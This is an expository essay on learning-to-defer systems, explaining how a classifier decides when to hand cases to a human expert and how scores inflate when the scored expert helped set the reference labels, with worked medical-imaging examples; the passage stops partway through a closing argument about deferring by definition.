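# Deferring to experts whose own labels define the ground truth

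## How a system learns when to defer to an expert

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to answer some cases itself and hand the rest to a human expert. It suits work where a model can handle some cases well enough but a person does better on others. Content moderation on large online platforms already works this way. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that catches the plainly prohibited posts and leaves the ambiguous ones to a human, who has the cultural context to judge them.

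To decide when to defer, a system must estimate how often the expert is right, and on which cases. It does this by comparing the expert's past answers with labels that its builders treat as correct. In some fields only other experts can supply those labels, and occasionally they come from the very expert being tested. Whether the system can still learn when to defer under those conditions depends largely on a detail of how it learns.

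### Classifier, expert and rejector

Suppose a system reads chest X-rays to check for conditions such as pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung. The classifier is a model that labels each film "effusion" or "no effusion". The expert is a radiologist who can read the same film. The rejector is the part of the system that decides whether to use the classifier's label or send the film to the radiologist.

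The rejector learns from past cases, each recorded as a triple (x, y, m), where x is the film, y is the reference label that the builders treat as correct when they score anyone, and m is the radiologist's label. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) set up the problem this way in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. Their method needs only samples of the expert's decisions, not an account of how the expert reasons, and it allows for an expert who knows things about the patient that the film does not show.

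### The deferral loss and the ideal rule

A loss is a number that training tries to make small. The deferral loss depends on who answered. If the classifier h answers, the loss is 1 when its label differs from y and 0 otherwise. If the rejector r defers, the loss is 1 when the radiologist's label differs from y and 0 otherwise, plus a fee c(x) for the radiologist's time. Let 1{…} equal 1 when the statement in the braces holds and 0 when it fails, and let r(x) = 1 mean "defer". The loss on one record is then

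1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + (1{m ≠ y} + c(x)) · 1{r(x) = 1}

and training aims at the lowest average over all cases. The fee can be zero, and in much of the theory it is. Four invented films show how the charges fall when the fee is 0.1.

| Film | Reference label | Radiologist's label | Classifier's label | Loss if the classifier answers | Loss if the system defers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | effusion | effusion | effusion | 0 | 0.1 |
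| B | effusion | effusion | no effusion | 1 | 0.1 |
| C | no effusion | effusion | no effusion | 0 | 1.1 |
| D | no effusion | effusion | effusion | 1 | 1.1 |

The total loss is 2 if the classifier labels all four films, 2.4 if the radiologist does, and 1.1 if the system defers only on film B, which is the lowest possible. On film D, the classifier and the radiologist both differ from the reference label, so deferring would only add the fee.

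On a new film the rejector has no reference label to consult and must go by probabilities. Write P(y = k | x) for the chance that a film like x carries the reference label k. The best the classifier can do is to name the most probable label, and its expected loss is then 1 minus that label's probability. Deferring has an expected loss of 1 − P(m = y | x) + c(x). Comparing the two gives the ideal rule, which is to defer when

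P(m = y | x) − maxₖ P(y = k | x) > c(x)

or, in words, when the expert's chance of being right exceeds the model's by more than the fee. Suppose that on a certain kind of hazy film the classifier's best label is right 80 percent of the time and the radiologist's 90 percent. A fee of 0.05 leaves deferral worthwhile and a fee of 0.15 does not.

Nalisnick and colleagues explain that an expert can beat a classifier that already names the most probable label because the expert can have extra information. If a radiologist has no extra information, and only the film links the radiologist's label to the reference label, the radiologist is right with probability Σₖ P(y = k | x) · P(m = k | x). This is a weighted average of the label probabilities, so it cannot exceed the largest of them, which is the classifier's probability of being right. A radiologist who knows the patient's history can exceed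 this limit. Even without extra information, a radiologist can beat an ordinary classifier, since a model trained on limited data may be much less accurate than the ideal one.

### How the method developed

David Madras and colleagues introduced learning to defer in *Predict Responsibly* (2017). *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) describes a long line of earlier work on "rejection", which let a model decline a case, usually for a constant penalty that didn't depend on how good the person who then took the case was. Madras and colleagues made the penalty depend on that person's own decisions.

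Mozannar and Sontag then dealt with a difficulty in the training. The deferral loss jumps between fixed values, which gives a learning algorithm no slope to follow, so in practice one minimises a smooth substitute, a surrogate loss. Theirs was the first for this problem with a proof of consistency, meaning that a system which minimises it perfectly ends up following the ideal rule. It treats "defer" as one more label beside the ordinary ones, gives every label a share p of the system's confidence, and takes the form

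−log p(y | x) − 1{m = y} · log p(defer | x)

The first term falls as the system puts more confidence in the reference label. The second term falls as it puts more confidence in deferring, and appears only on records where the radiologist's label matches the reference label. At the minimum, p(k | x) is proportional to P(y = k | x), and p(defer | x) is proportional to P(m = y | x) with the same constant. Picking the largest share therefore reproduces the ideal rule with a fee of zero.

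Recent work with several experts keeps the same loss and adds a term for each expert. Mao, Mohri and Zhong let the penalty for deferring to expert j be αⱼ · 1{expert j's label ≠ y} + βⱼ, where αⱼ weights errors and βⱼ is a constant. Their later paper (2025) describes the plain error, with αⱼ = 1 and βⱼ = 0, as a common choice. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues also use that version in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026). They define an expert's "utility" as the probability that the expert's label equals y, and show that the ideal decision depends only on the highest utility and the highest label probability.

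For most of this history, the experts in tests on medical data were simulated. In Mozannar and Sontag's chest X-ray experiment, the simulated radiologist gave the reference label with a fixed probability on X-rays that showed support devices, and with an equal or lower fixed probability on the rest. The reasoning was that a patient with such a device may have a medical history that the expert knows. In a simulation like this, the researchers set how often the expert is right.

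Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, ran what they believe is the first test on medical images with labels from real readers. Their main dataset holds 324 chest X-rays with readings by up to ten radiologists, which they pooled into one composite reader because different radiologists had read different films. On average, the AI model scored 92.0 percent and the unaided composite reader 91.9 percent. The model was ahead by the widest margins on effusions, enlarged hearts and fractures but behind on some other findings, a situation in which deferral should help.

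On this dataset, nevertheless, the best version of plain deferral reached 92.0 percent, the same as the model alone. Sun and colleagues suspect that the rejector overfitted, learning chance patterns in a small sample. When they added a third option, deferring to a radiologist who also sees the AI's output, the system reached 97.5 percent while deferring about 38 percent of cases. It did so without using the images, and a rejector whose only input was the finding in question did as well as any. On two larger datasets, plain deferral beat the better of the model and the human by 1.3 and 4.0 percentage points, but the researchers had simulated the AI's labels for those datasets. Evidence from real readers and a real model is still limited.

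### Where the reference label comes from

All these versions count the expert as right when the expert's label, m, equals the reference label, y. Training uses the expert's label only in that comparison. Mozannar and Sontag rely on this when only some records have an expert's label. They train a small model to predict whether the expert's label will differ from the reference, and use its predictions to fill in the missing comparisons, ignoring which wrong label the expert might have chosen.

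The reference label is the answer somebody recorded, while the true label is the correct answer, where there is one, whether or not anyone has recorded it. For example, a patient may have fluid around the lung even if a spreadsheet entry reads "no effusion". The formulas above use y and have no separate symbol for the true label, which causes no problems as long as the two labels match.

How safe that assumption is depends on where the reference label came from. The label can come from a later outcome or test, such as a CT scan or needle that finds the fluid. In mathematics and programming, it can come from a formal check, such as running a proof through a proof checker. Otherwise, it comes from the judgment of other experts.

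Medicine relies heavily on expert judgment because a definitive test of every finding on every film would be slow, expensive and, for some findings, invasive, whereas hospital archives already hold a radiologist's written report for most films. *CheXpert* (2019), a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays that much of this research uses, takes its training labels from such reports using an automatic labeller. For its test set of 500 studies, five radiologists provided consensus labels, and the researchers then compared their model with three other radiologists. Newer collections still depend on radiologists. For the *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026), a language model extracted labels from reports, and 17 specialist radiologists from four countries checked them against the films, three to each study. They saw the suggested labels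 and marked whether they agreed with all of them, mostly agreed, or disagreed.

The source of the labels also affects how accurate a classifier can become. Mozannar and Sontag observe that they judge correctness on chest X-rays by what expert radiologists conclude from the film alone. A flexible enough classifier with enough data could learn to reproduce those conclusions perfectly and would then never need to defer. Mozannar and Sontag hid the left part of each film from the classifier to study a case where the expert keeps an advantage.

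Research evaluation relies on expert judgment for a different reason. Someone choosing between two proposed experiments has to decide before either has run, and even afterwards only the chosen one will have a result. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) therefore scores AI models on 92 pairs of AI safety proposals by how often the models prefer the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. It estimates that human researchers would match those preferences 77 percent of the time; the model Fable 5 matched them 60 percent of the time. *SoundnessBench* (2026) has two sets of reference labels for some of its research proposals, one derived from the machine-learning conference ICLR and one from experts who read only the proposal. It swaps the labels while keeping the proposals and the models' answers fixed, so any change in a model's score comes from the choice of labels.

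Research proposals can also be checked against what researchers later do. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gives AI agents the literature of a research area up to the end of 2025 and compares the proposals they write with the papers that the same community published in 2026. Like a medical outcome, these publications are a later event, but they reflect what researchers chose to work on and managed to publish, so the comparison still depends on expert judgment.

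### Accuracy and agreement

From here on, accuracy means how often someone's label matches the true label. Agreement means how often it matches another recorded label, either the reference label or a colleague's. Computing agreement requires only two sets of labels for the same items, while computing accuracy requires the true labels or a gold standard, which is a source of reference labels reliable enough to stand in for them.

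An expert's labels can differ widely from a dataset's published labels. For *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two board-certified radiologists labelled 120 images from CheXpert and a similar public collection, MIMIC-CXR. Each agreed with the published labels less than 60 percent of the time. The researchers treat this as a warning about the quality of the published labels, which is plausible, since an automatic labeller had produced them from written reports. But the low agreement alone can't show whether the errors are in the published labels or in the radiologists' own.

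If the aim is to get patients' diagnoses right, the ideal rule is to defer when the deferral advantage, the expert's accuracy minus the model's on a given kind of case, exceeds the fee. Training records of the form (x, y, m) instead give the difference between how often the expert agrees with the recorded label y and how often the model does. The 91.9 percent that Sun and colleagues report for their unaided readers is also, strictly speaking, a rate of agreement, the share of pooled readings that matched the labels the dataset treats as correct.

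## When the expert being scored also wrote the labels

An expert's agreement with the reference label can differ from the expert's accuracy, and the size of the difference depends on who produced the label. The expert may have produced it alone, may have been one of several people on the panel that produced it, or may have had no part in it but come from the same pool as the panel, with the same training and habits.

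Medical researchers call this problem incorporation bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes it as the bias that arises when the test under study forms part of the reference standard, the medical term for the source of the reference labels. In a deferral system, the expert being scored takes the place of the test. Incorporation bias makes a test look better than it is, both at detecting disease and at ruling it out in healthy patients. The bias is common when the reference standard is a clinician's judgement, because the clinician often used the test to reach the diagnosis.

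### Three degrees of overlap

Suppose a hospital takes its reference labels from archived reports, and the system will defer to the radiologist who wrote them. The expert's label m and the reference label y are then the same entry, and the radiologist scores 100 percent however many effusions the reports missed. In the ideal rule, P(m = y | x) becomes 1 for every film, so the rule is now to defer when

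1 − maxₖ P(y = k | x) > c(x)

The radiologist's skill no longer affects when the system defers. It defers whenever the classifier is unsure enough of what the radiologist would write, much like older rejection methods that ignored the person's skill. A second reading of the same films would bring the radiologist's score below 100 percent, but that score would measure consistency rather than accuracy, because people can repeat their mistakes.

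If the expert sits on the panel that sets the reference label, their vote pulls the label towards their own answer. On a yes/no question with a panel of three, that vote decides the label whenever the other two members split, so the expert is always scored as correct on those cases. These are also likely to be the harder cases, where a deferral system most needs an accurate estimate of the expert's skill.

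A held-out expert's labels do not count toward the ground truth. *Learn2Agree* (2021) describes this arrangement in the test set of MURA, a collection of about 40,000 X-rays of arms, hands and shoulders. Six radiologists labelled the 556 test images. The majority vote of three of them, picked at random, became the ground truth. The other three were scored against it using kappa, a measure of agreement that adjusts for matches by chance, and got 0.731, 0.763 and 0.778. In CheXpert's test set, the experts being scored were also separate from those who set the ground truth.

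A panel can still be wrong when the expert being scored is held out of it. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of AI for detecting inflammation at the root of a tooth, separates the independence of a reference from its accuracy. Someone who reads a three-dimensional dental scan without seeing the ordinary X-ray provides a reference that is independent of the X-ray, but such scans detect only 89 to 91 percent of the disease that tissue samples confirm. Likewise, when the panel is wrong, a held-out expert loses a point for the right answer and gains one for making the same mistake. Shared mistakes are a real risk among colleagues who trained together.

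### Three experts and a model

A small example shows how much these arrangements matter. Three experts answer a yes/no question about each of 1,000 cases, and their majority vote is the reference label. Each is right 80 percent of the time, whichever answer is correct, and their errors are independent. A fourth, equally accurate expert is left out of the vote. A model is right 82 percent of the time, and its errors are independent of all the experts' errors. The true deferral advantage is therefore −2 points, so if the cases are all alike, the system should never defer.

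For one panel member, call her Anna, the expected counts are as follows.

| Anna | The other two members | Cases | Majority vote | Does Anna match it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | both right | 512 | right | yes |
| right | one right, one wrong | 256 | right | yes |
| right | both wrong | 32 | wrong | no |
| wrong | both right | 128 | right | no |
| wrong | one right, one wrong | 64 | wrong | yes |
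| wrong | both wrong | 8 | wrong | yes |

The top row is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 1,000. The second is 0.8 × (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) × 1,000, with the 2 included because either colleague could be the one who is right. The other rows are calculated the same way.

The vote is right on 512 + 256 + 128 = 896 cases, or 89.6 percent. Anna matches it on 512 + 256 + 64 + 8 = 840, or 84 percent, although she is right on only 800. Her score includes 72 cases on which she and the panel are both wrong, and on 64 of those her own vote made the panel wrong. When her colleagues split, as they do on 320 cases, her vote decides the label, so she scores 100 percent on those cases while being right on 80 percent of them.

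The fourth expert and the model have no vote. If someone's accuracy is a and the reference label's accuracy is q, and their errors are independent, the two match when both are right or both are wrong. On a yes/no question this has probability

a·q + (1 − a)·(1 − q)

For the held-out expert, that is 0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104 = 0.738. For the model, it is 0.82 × 0.896 + 0.18 × 0.104 = 0.753. If the reference were Anna's own label, q would be 0.8 and the model would score 0.82 × 0.8 + 0.18 × 0.2 = 0.692.

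| Source of the reference label | Expert's score | Model's score | Apparent deferral advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expert alone | 100% | 69.2% | +30.8 points |
| A panel that includes the expert | 84.0% | 75.3% | +8.7 points |
| A panel that excludes the expert | 73.8% | 75.3% | −1.6 points |
| The true labels | 80.0% | 82.0% | −2.0 points |

(The differences use the unrounded scores.) The expert is equally good in every row. A rejector that learned from Anna's panel records would defer every case to her if the fee were below 8.7 points. Doing so would raise the system's measured accuracy from 75.3 to 84.0 percent but lower its real accuracy from 82 to 80 percent.

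The held-out comparison ranks the expert and the model correctly but slightly understates the gap between them. The ranking is correct because the errors are independent, so the panel's mistakes lower the expert's and the model's scores in the same way. If errors are shared, the ranking can be wrong.

A larger panel dilutes each member's vote, but slowly. With five members of the same skill, a panel member scores 81.4 percent and the model 78.3. With seven, the scores are 80.6 and 79.9. The model scores higher only when the panel reaches nine members, by 80.7 to 80.3.

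### Panel members in deferral research

*Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (2024) tests deferral on three image collections labelled by real readers, with the majority vote as the ground truth, so the readers are scored against votes they took part in. In Chaoyang, a set of colon tissue images, the three pathologists score 91, 88 and 99 percent. In MiceBone, a set of microscope images of collagen fibres, eight annotators score between 84 and 86 percent. On chest X-rays, the three readers score about 89, 94 and 80 percent.

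Chaoyang's original test set contained only images on which all three pathologists agreed, so each of them would have scored 100 percent on it. The 2024 paper re-split the data so that the test set would also include images on which they disagreed. That makes the test more realistic, but the pathologists are still scored against labels they helped set.

The third pathologist's score of 99 percent could come from an outstanding reader, or from a typical one whose colleagues each had a few habits of their own. When a panel of three splits two to one, exactly one member is marked wrong. So if no image drew three different labels, the pathologists' shortfalls of 9, 12 and 1 percentage points add up to the share of images on which they disagreed, about 22 percent. The third pathologist was in the majority on nearly all of those images.

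Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, give the Chaoyang pathologists' accuracies as 87, 91 and 99 percent. They call the third a "near-oracle", meaning someone who is almost always right, and leave that reader out of their pool of experts. If the reference label is again the majority vote of all three, it still includes the third reader's votes, and at least one of the two remaining pathologists must match it on every image with a majority. A system that always picked a pathologist who matched the label would score 100 percent on those images. In the example above, the same system would also score 100 percent, but it could give the true label on only 96 percent of cases, because both experts are wrong on the other 4 percent.

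Liu and colleagues describe a match between the expert's label and the reference label as an unbiased estimator of the expert's accuracy, which is true because they define accuracy as agreement with the reference label. But it can be a badly biased estimate of how often the expert is right, as Anna's 84 percent shows.

A model's own output can also be part of the ground truth it is scored against. In their commentary *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, Joslyn, Faulkner and colleagues (2025) criticise a study that compared a commercial AI product with 11 radiologists on X-rays of 50 dogs and cats. The study's ground truth for each finding was the median opinion of the AI and the radiologists who had read the case, who numbered fewer than six on average. Joslyn and colleagues call this "a form of circular logic". They also object that the study used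 agreement among the same observers, including the AI, to sort findings into clear and ambiguous ones, so an easy finding could count as ambiguous because the AI had got it wrong. If the panel in the example above had consisted of the model and two of the experts, the model would have scored 85.2 percent.

Removing the expert from the panel can make the labels less accurate. *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn's disease)*, the protocol for a trial comparing two kinds of bowel scan, relies on a consensus panel because no single test settles whether and where a patient has active Crohn's disease. If the panel sees the scans being tested, the trial may overestimate their accuracy. If it doesn't, the panel may lack information it needs and misclassify patients. The panel could form an opinion without the scans and revise it after seeing them, but the protocol rejects this compromise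 as impractical on a large scale.

Leaving Anna out of a panel of three means discarding the 320 of 1,000 cases on which her two colleagues disagree, because those have no majority. On the other 680, the colleagues' shared label is right 94 percent of the time. Scored against it, Anna gets 76.5 percent and the model 78.2, which correctly ranks the model higher. But in real data, the discarded cases would tend to be the difficult ones, and a rejector trained without them would learn little about when an expert's help is worth having. Recruiting more readers, as MURA did, avoids the problem but takes up more readers' time.

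### Experts built from the reference label

Many deferral experiments, such as Mozannar and Sontag's on chest X-rays, replace the human expert with a program that generates the expert's labels from the reference labels. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) simulates an expert whose performance changes over a working session. The simulated expert gives the reference label with probability w, its current performance, and otherwise picks one of the other labels at random. In one example setting, w starts at 0.9, rises to 1 as the expert warms up, and then falls towards 0.7. For Chaoyang, the paper takes the pathologists' majority vote as the reference label and corrupts it in this way, so it uses the pathologists' own labels only to compute the vote.

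Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, give their experts specialities instead. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, each of their ten experts always gives the reference label for eight classes and a wrong one for the other two, so each expert is right about 80 percent of the time. They chose this accuracy because a system rarely defers to very weak experts, and very strong ones make the classifier redundant. They also kept the classifier small, with 76.3 percent accuracy, because a modern one would do so well on CIFAR-10 that there would be little reason to defer.

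The benefit of deferral in such a test depends largely on these choices. Ramgolam and colleagues' main system beats the classifier alone by 12.7 points when the experts know eight classes and by 4.9 points when they know five, but does 3.6 points worse when they know two. These results show how the method responds to experts of different strengths, but not how strong any real expert is.

Such specialists are common. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2025) also gives each expert a distinct domain. Liu and colleagues simulate experts on animals who are right on 94 percent of images from their own two classes and 75 percent of images of other living things, and who guess on the rest. In a test on news articles, *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) uses three experts who each know two of the four categories and guess on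 the others. Their overall scores are 62.2, 61.1 and 50.0 percent.

In all these programs, the simulated expert's answer starts from the reference label. Suppose a tissue image is labeled "normal" but the tissue is cancerous. A simulated pathologist who copies the label scores a point for repeating its mistake, while any other answer counts as an error even if it is true, as it must be on a yes/no question. The tissue's true state affects the pathologist's answer only through the label, so the test doesn't simulate an expert who can recognize that a label is wrong.

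### Crowd labels in CIFAR-10H

CIFAR-10H, which adds human answers to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, comes closer to real experts. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, report that 2,571 people labelled 200 images each, giving every image between 47 and 63 answers. The average participant was right 94.87 percent of the time. In their experiment, the best expert scored 98.95 percent, and their three models scored between 91.4 and 93.2 percent.

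These people saw the pictures, so some of them may have been right where CIFAR-10's label is wrong. But researchers score them against that label, so a correct answer then counts as a mistake. The average participant's shortfall of about 5 points therefore mixes human errors with label errors, and we can't separate the two from the score alone.

This matters little for the best expert. Correcting one wrong label changes the gap between expert and model by at most two cases, which happens when the expert matched the wrong label and the model gave the true one. The best expert leads the strongest model by 5.8 points, so at least 2.9 percent of the labels would have to be wrong, all to the model's disadvantage, to close the gap. A lead of half a point would be much less secure.

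Researchers often alter the crowd's answers before using them. To train the rival methods, Bary and colleagues needed expert labels for CIFAR-10's training images, which the crowd had not seen. They generated these labels from the experts' patterns of confusion on the test images. If people called 3 percent of cats dogs, for example, the generated expert would too, but every cat would be equally likely to be called a dog. Montreuil and colleagues draw a fresh sample of answers for each image, so each "expert" is a different person from one image to the next.

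Dang and colleagues sort the answers into three groups and treat each group as one expert, who gives an answer drawn at random from the group. They then add noise to each expert's answers outside four classes that the expert is supposed to know, which lowers the three experts' accuracies to 44.5, 44.3 and 43.2 percent. The people who gave the original answers were right about 95 percent of the time, so these accuracies are mostly a result of the added noise. The researchers also add noise to the images to make the classifier's task harder, so that consulting an expert is worthwhile.

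### What a known answer makes possible

The case for simulated experts is that researchers can check an algorithm only if they know what it should have done. Montreuil and colleagues point out that synthetic experts let researchers control the accuracy profile exactly, and Ramgolam and colleagues wanted a "controlled and reproducible environment". If researchers set the expert's accuracy on every class, they can work out when the system should defer and see whether it does. The fatigue experiments have another reason to simulate, because a stored label doesn't show how the same pathologist would have read the same image 200 cases later.

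Liu and colleagues' main finding shows the value of this control. Adding an expert should never lower the best accuracy a system can reach, since the system can ignore the new one. Yet when they raised the number of simulated animal experts from 4 to 20, the error of a system using a standard loss rose from 18.5 to 21.1 percent. Because they had built the experts, they knew that the larger group had more to offer and that the fault had to lie in the training. With 20 real pathologists, one could have suspected that the later recruits were worse. Liu and colleagues traced the fault to the loss, which adds up the accuracies of all the experts. As this sum grows, the system's confidence in the ordinary labels shrinks, and the best label becomes harder to tell from the second best. Their corrected loss kept the error at about 18 percent throughout.

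This is a good defence of the experiments as tests of algorithms, but it doesn't support claims about how much a hospital would gain by deferring to its own radiologists. Montreuil and colleagues accept a version of this limit. They say that experiments with synthetic experts don't show whether the same training problems appear with real people, whose errors are correlated, so they test this on CIFAR-10H.

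A simulation needs a known answer, but its experts don't have to be built from the reference label. Dang and colleagues argue that expert reliability only makes sense "relative to a consistent source of truth", but a simulation can keep that truth separate from the label used for scoring. One of their own tests nearly does this. They generate artificial cases in six classes and, at the start of the run, change the label of 30 percent of the cases in the classes that the experts know. Their skilled experts give the changed label every time. This is reasonable if the change represents something real that the experts know and the classifier can't see. If it represents a recording error, the experts are reproducing the error and being scored as correct. In that case, experts who gave the original label would be right every time but would start with a score of 70 percent in their own classes,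 and the researchers could measure how often a rejector wrongly learned to withhold cases from them.

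## Whether there is a right answer beyond what experts say

In the three-expert example, every case has a true label, which the experts sometimes miss. Assuming that a true label exists is reasonable when the question is whether there is fluid around a lung, but less obviously so when it is whether a joke is offensive. If the right answer is only what experts think it is, scoring an expert against expert opinion may not be a mistake.

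Experts can disagree in three ways that look the same in a spreadsheet of labels. If one dermatologist labels a photograph of a dark spot "melanoma", a dangerous skin cancer, and another labels it "mole", one of them may have made a mistake, such as overlooking a feature or clicking on the wrong entry. Or the photograph may show too little to settle the matter, so that both reasoned well but one was wrong. In both cases, there is a fact about whether the patient has melanoma. When two moderators disagree about a joke, there may be no further fact that makes either of them wrong.

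### Mistakes and missing information

In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) distinguish annotation uncertainty, which comes from the labelling process (slips, inexperience, bias and clumsy software), from inherent uncertainty, which comes from having too little information. More labellers or better training can reduce annotation uncertainty, but inherent uncertainty generally remains however many people look at the same photograph. Disputes over the categories themselves also count as inherent uncertainty, so the scheme does not separate out questions that have no right answer.

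Inherent uncertainty limits accuracy to the probability of the most likely label, as it did for the radiologist who had only the film. If 70 percent of patients whose spots look identical in photographs have a mole and 30 percent have melanoma, the limit is 70 percent. Two readers who independently answered "mole" 70 percent of the time and "melanoma" 30 percent of the time would agree on only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 percent of these photographs, even though neither had overlooked anything.

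Stutz and colleagues studied 16,225 cases from 17 sites in California and Hawaii, 1,939 of them in the test set. Medical assistants took up to three photographs per case with consumer cameras. At least three dermatologists labelled each case, and the labels covered 419 conditions. A dermatologist could list several conditions, with a confidence score for each. The researchers used the scores only to rank the conditions, because different dermatologists' scores were not comparable.

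Earlier work on these data combined the rankings with a points system. A first choice earns 1 point, a second choice 1/2 and a third choice 1/3, and tied conditions share the points for their place. The condition with the most points becomes the reference label. In one case, six dermatologists gave these answers:

| Dermatologist | Answer, in order of preference | Points for haemangioma | Points for melanoma |
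|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pyogenic granuloma; haemangioma; melanoma | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 2 | angiokeratoma; atypical mole | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | haemangioma; then mole, melanoma and bruising tied | 1 | 1/6 |
| 4 | haemangioma, melanoma and skin tag tied | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 5 | melanoma | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | haemangioma; melanoma; mole | 1 | 1/2 |
| Total | | 2.83 | 2.33 |

The reference label is therefore haemangioma, a benign growth of blood vessels, although five of the six dermatologists listed melanoma and only four listed haemangioma. A deferral system that scored the fifth dermatologist against this label would count the answer "melanoma" as an error.

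Stutz and colleagues replaced the single winner with a statistical model that generates many sets of weights for the conditions, all plausible given the rankings. The weights vary less if one trusts the dermatologists more. The researchers then scored a classifier's three best guesses by how often they included the condition with the largest weight. On this case, one classifier guessed haemangioma and two kinds of mole. The old scoring counted that as right, but the new scoring gave it 0.70 with one statistical model and 0.52 with another, because melanoma often had the largest weight.

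For at least a quarter of the test cases, it was clearly uncertain which condition ranked first. At a medium level of trust in the dermatologists, a classifier's measured accuracy could vary by up to 4 percentage points, depending on which plausible set of weights was used to determine the correct answers. The old scoring method typically gave higher figures than the new one. When the researchers required a classifier's top two or three guesses to match the top two or three conditions exactly, scores fell much further and the ranking of the four classifiers changed.

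How far the scores fall depends on the level of trust, which the researchers varied because they had no good way to measure it. Their results show that a single accuracy figure leaves out a range of possible values, but not where in that range the classifier's real accuracy lies.

To find out why the labels differed, they informally discussed some of the most uncertain cases with just two dermatologists, who attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images and only a little to mistakes. The researchers also found at least 250 cases that stayed uncertain however much they trusted the labels, and took this as further evidence of inherent uncertainty. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because they simulated greater trust by counting the same answers more heavily. An even split stays even under that method, though new dermatologists might have broken the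 tie.

Information missing from a photograph may still be available in the clinic, where a dermatologist can question the patient or order a test. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, observed managers at a major US hospital as they evaluated five AI tools. All five had scored well against labels from qualified experts, but none met expectations when the managers tried them in practice. The managers realized that the labels recorded experts' conclusions but left out the know-how experts use to handle uncertain cases. A rejector may therefore learn how accurate experts are when working from a screen, then hand cases to experts who can see the patient in person. It would then underestimate the value of deferring.

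### A tumour, a grade and an offensive post

Whether a spot is a melanoma doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of the photograph. If one dermatologist says yes and another says no, one of them is wrong, even if neither is to blame, and a biopsy could show which. Biopsies need interpreting too, and *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) describes agreement on them in dermatology as only moderate. There is still a right answer, but this disagreement makes it harder to establish.

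Some diseases have less clear boundaries. In endometriosis, tissue similar to the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body, and scans, surgical reports and tissue samples often lead to different conclusions. *The problem with the 'truth'* (2026) attributes the discrepancies partly to observers, partly to differences between types of scan, and partly to the biology of the disease. It proposes labels that give a likelihood instead of a yes or no.

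A severity grade depends on a convention as well as on the patient. Suppose a committee has defined the narrowing of an artery as "severe" from 70 percent upwards. The committee could lower the threshold to 60, but while it stays at 70, a radiologist who measures 75 percent and writes "moderate" has made a mistake.

The dermatology data include a risk grade set by convention. A fixed table assigns every condition a low, medium or high risk, so melanoma is high-risk for every patient. The table determines the risk once the condition is known, but it doesn't determine which condition a patient has. Replacing the 419 conditions with three grades made the labels more certain on average, but many cases remained very uncertain because the dermatologists had listed conditions from different grades.

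Whether there is a right answer about an offensive post depends largely on the exact question. If the question is whether the post breaks a platform's written rule, a moderator can misapply the rule, just as a radiologist can misapply a scale. If the question is whether the post would offend the people it describes, the answer is a fact about those people, which an outsider may not know. If the question is simply "Is this offensive?", there may be no right answer beyond the experts' judgments. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, argue that there is sometimes no ground truth, either because the question is too vague or because reasonable people who fully understand it still differ.

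An experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues shows that the wording of a question can change how people label an item. The researchers asked some questions about whether an item had certain features, such as whether an outfit matched a description, and others about whether it broke a rule based on the same features, such as a dress code. People were less likely to say that an item broke the rule than that it had the features, perhaps because they considered what would happen to the rule-breaker. So when two people's labels differ, they may have been answering different questions.

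### A ruling that is final but wrong

No higher court can overturn the rulings of a court of last resort, so it may seem the best example of an expert who can't be wrong. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart examined this idea in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), by comparing the court to the scorer in a game. The players first keep score themselves by applying the scoring rule, then appoint an official scorer whose decisions are final. After that, the players' own statements of the score don't affect the result, and the score can appear to be whatever the scorer says it is.

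Hart accepts that the scorer's ruling is final, but denies that the scoring rule is whatever the scorer says. If a cricket scorer records a run when the batsman never moved, the run counts, but the scorer has still made a mistake, because the rule hasn't changed and the scorer has a duty to apply it. If the only rule were the scorer's own choice, people would be playing a different game, which Hart calls "scorer's discretion". In that game the scorer's rulings could be neither right nor wrong, because there would be no other rule to check them against.

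Hart thinks the same holds for courts. Legal rules are vague at the edges, where judges have to choose, and their choices matter more than a scorer's because they set precedents. But rules also have a core of settled meaning, and a final ruling that contradicts it is wrong even though it stands. If a court regularly ignored the settled rules and everyone accepted its rulings, though, the system would have turned into scorer's discretion.

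Hart also observes that a player who states the score is applying the same rule as the scorer, not predicting what the scorer will say, so the player may be right when the scorer is wrong. The player could only predict in a game of "scorer's discretion", where the score is whatever the scorer says it is. Similarly, a classifier tested against an expert's own labels is graded only on how well it predicts those labels, whatever the question is about.

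### The argument for deferring by definition

Someone might still argue that in certain fields a system can't go wrong by deferring:

1. The right answer to a question of this kind is whatever qualified experts judge it to be.
2. This person is a qualified expert.
3. Therefore, whatever this person judges is the right answer.

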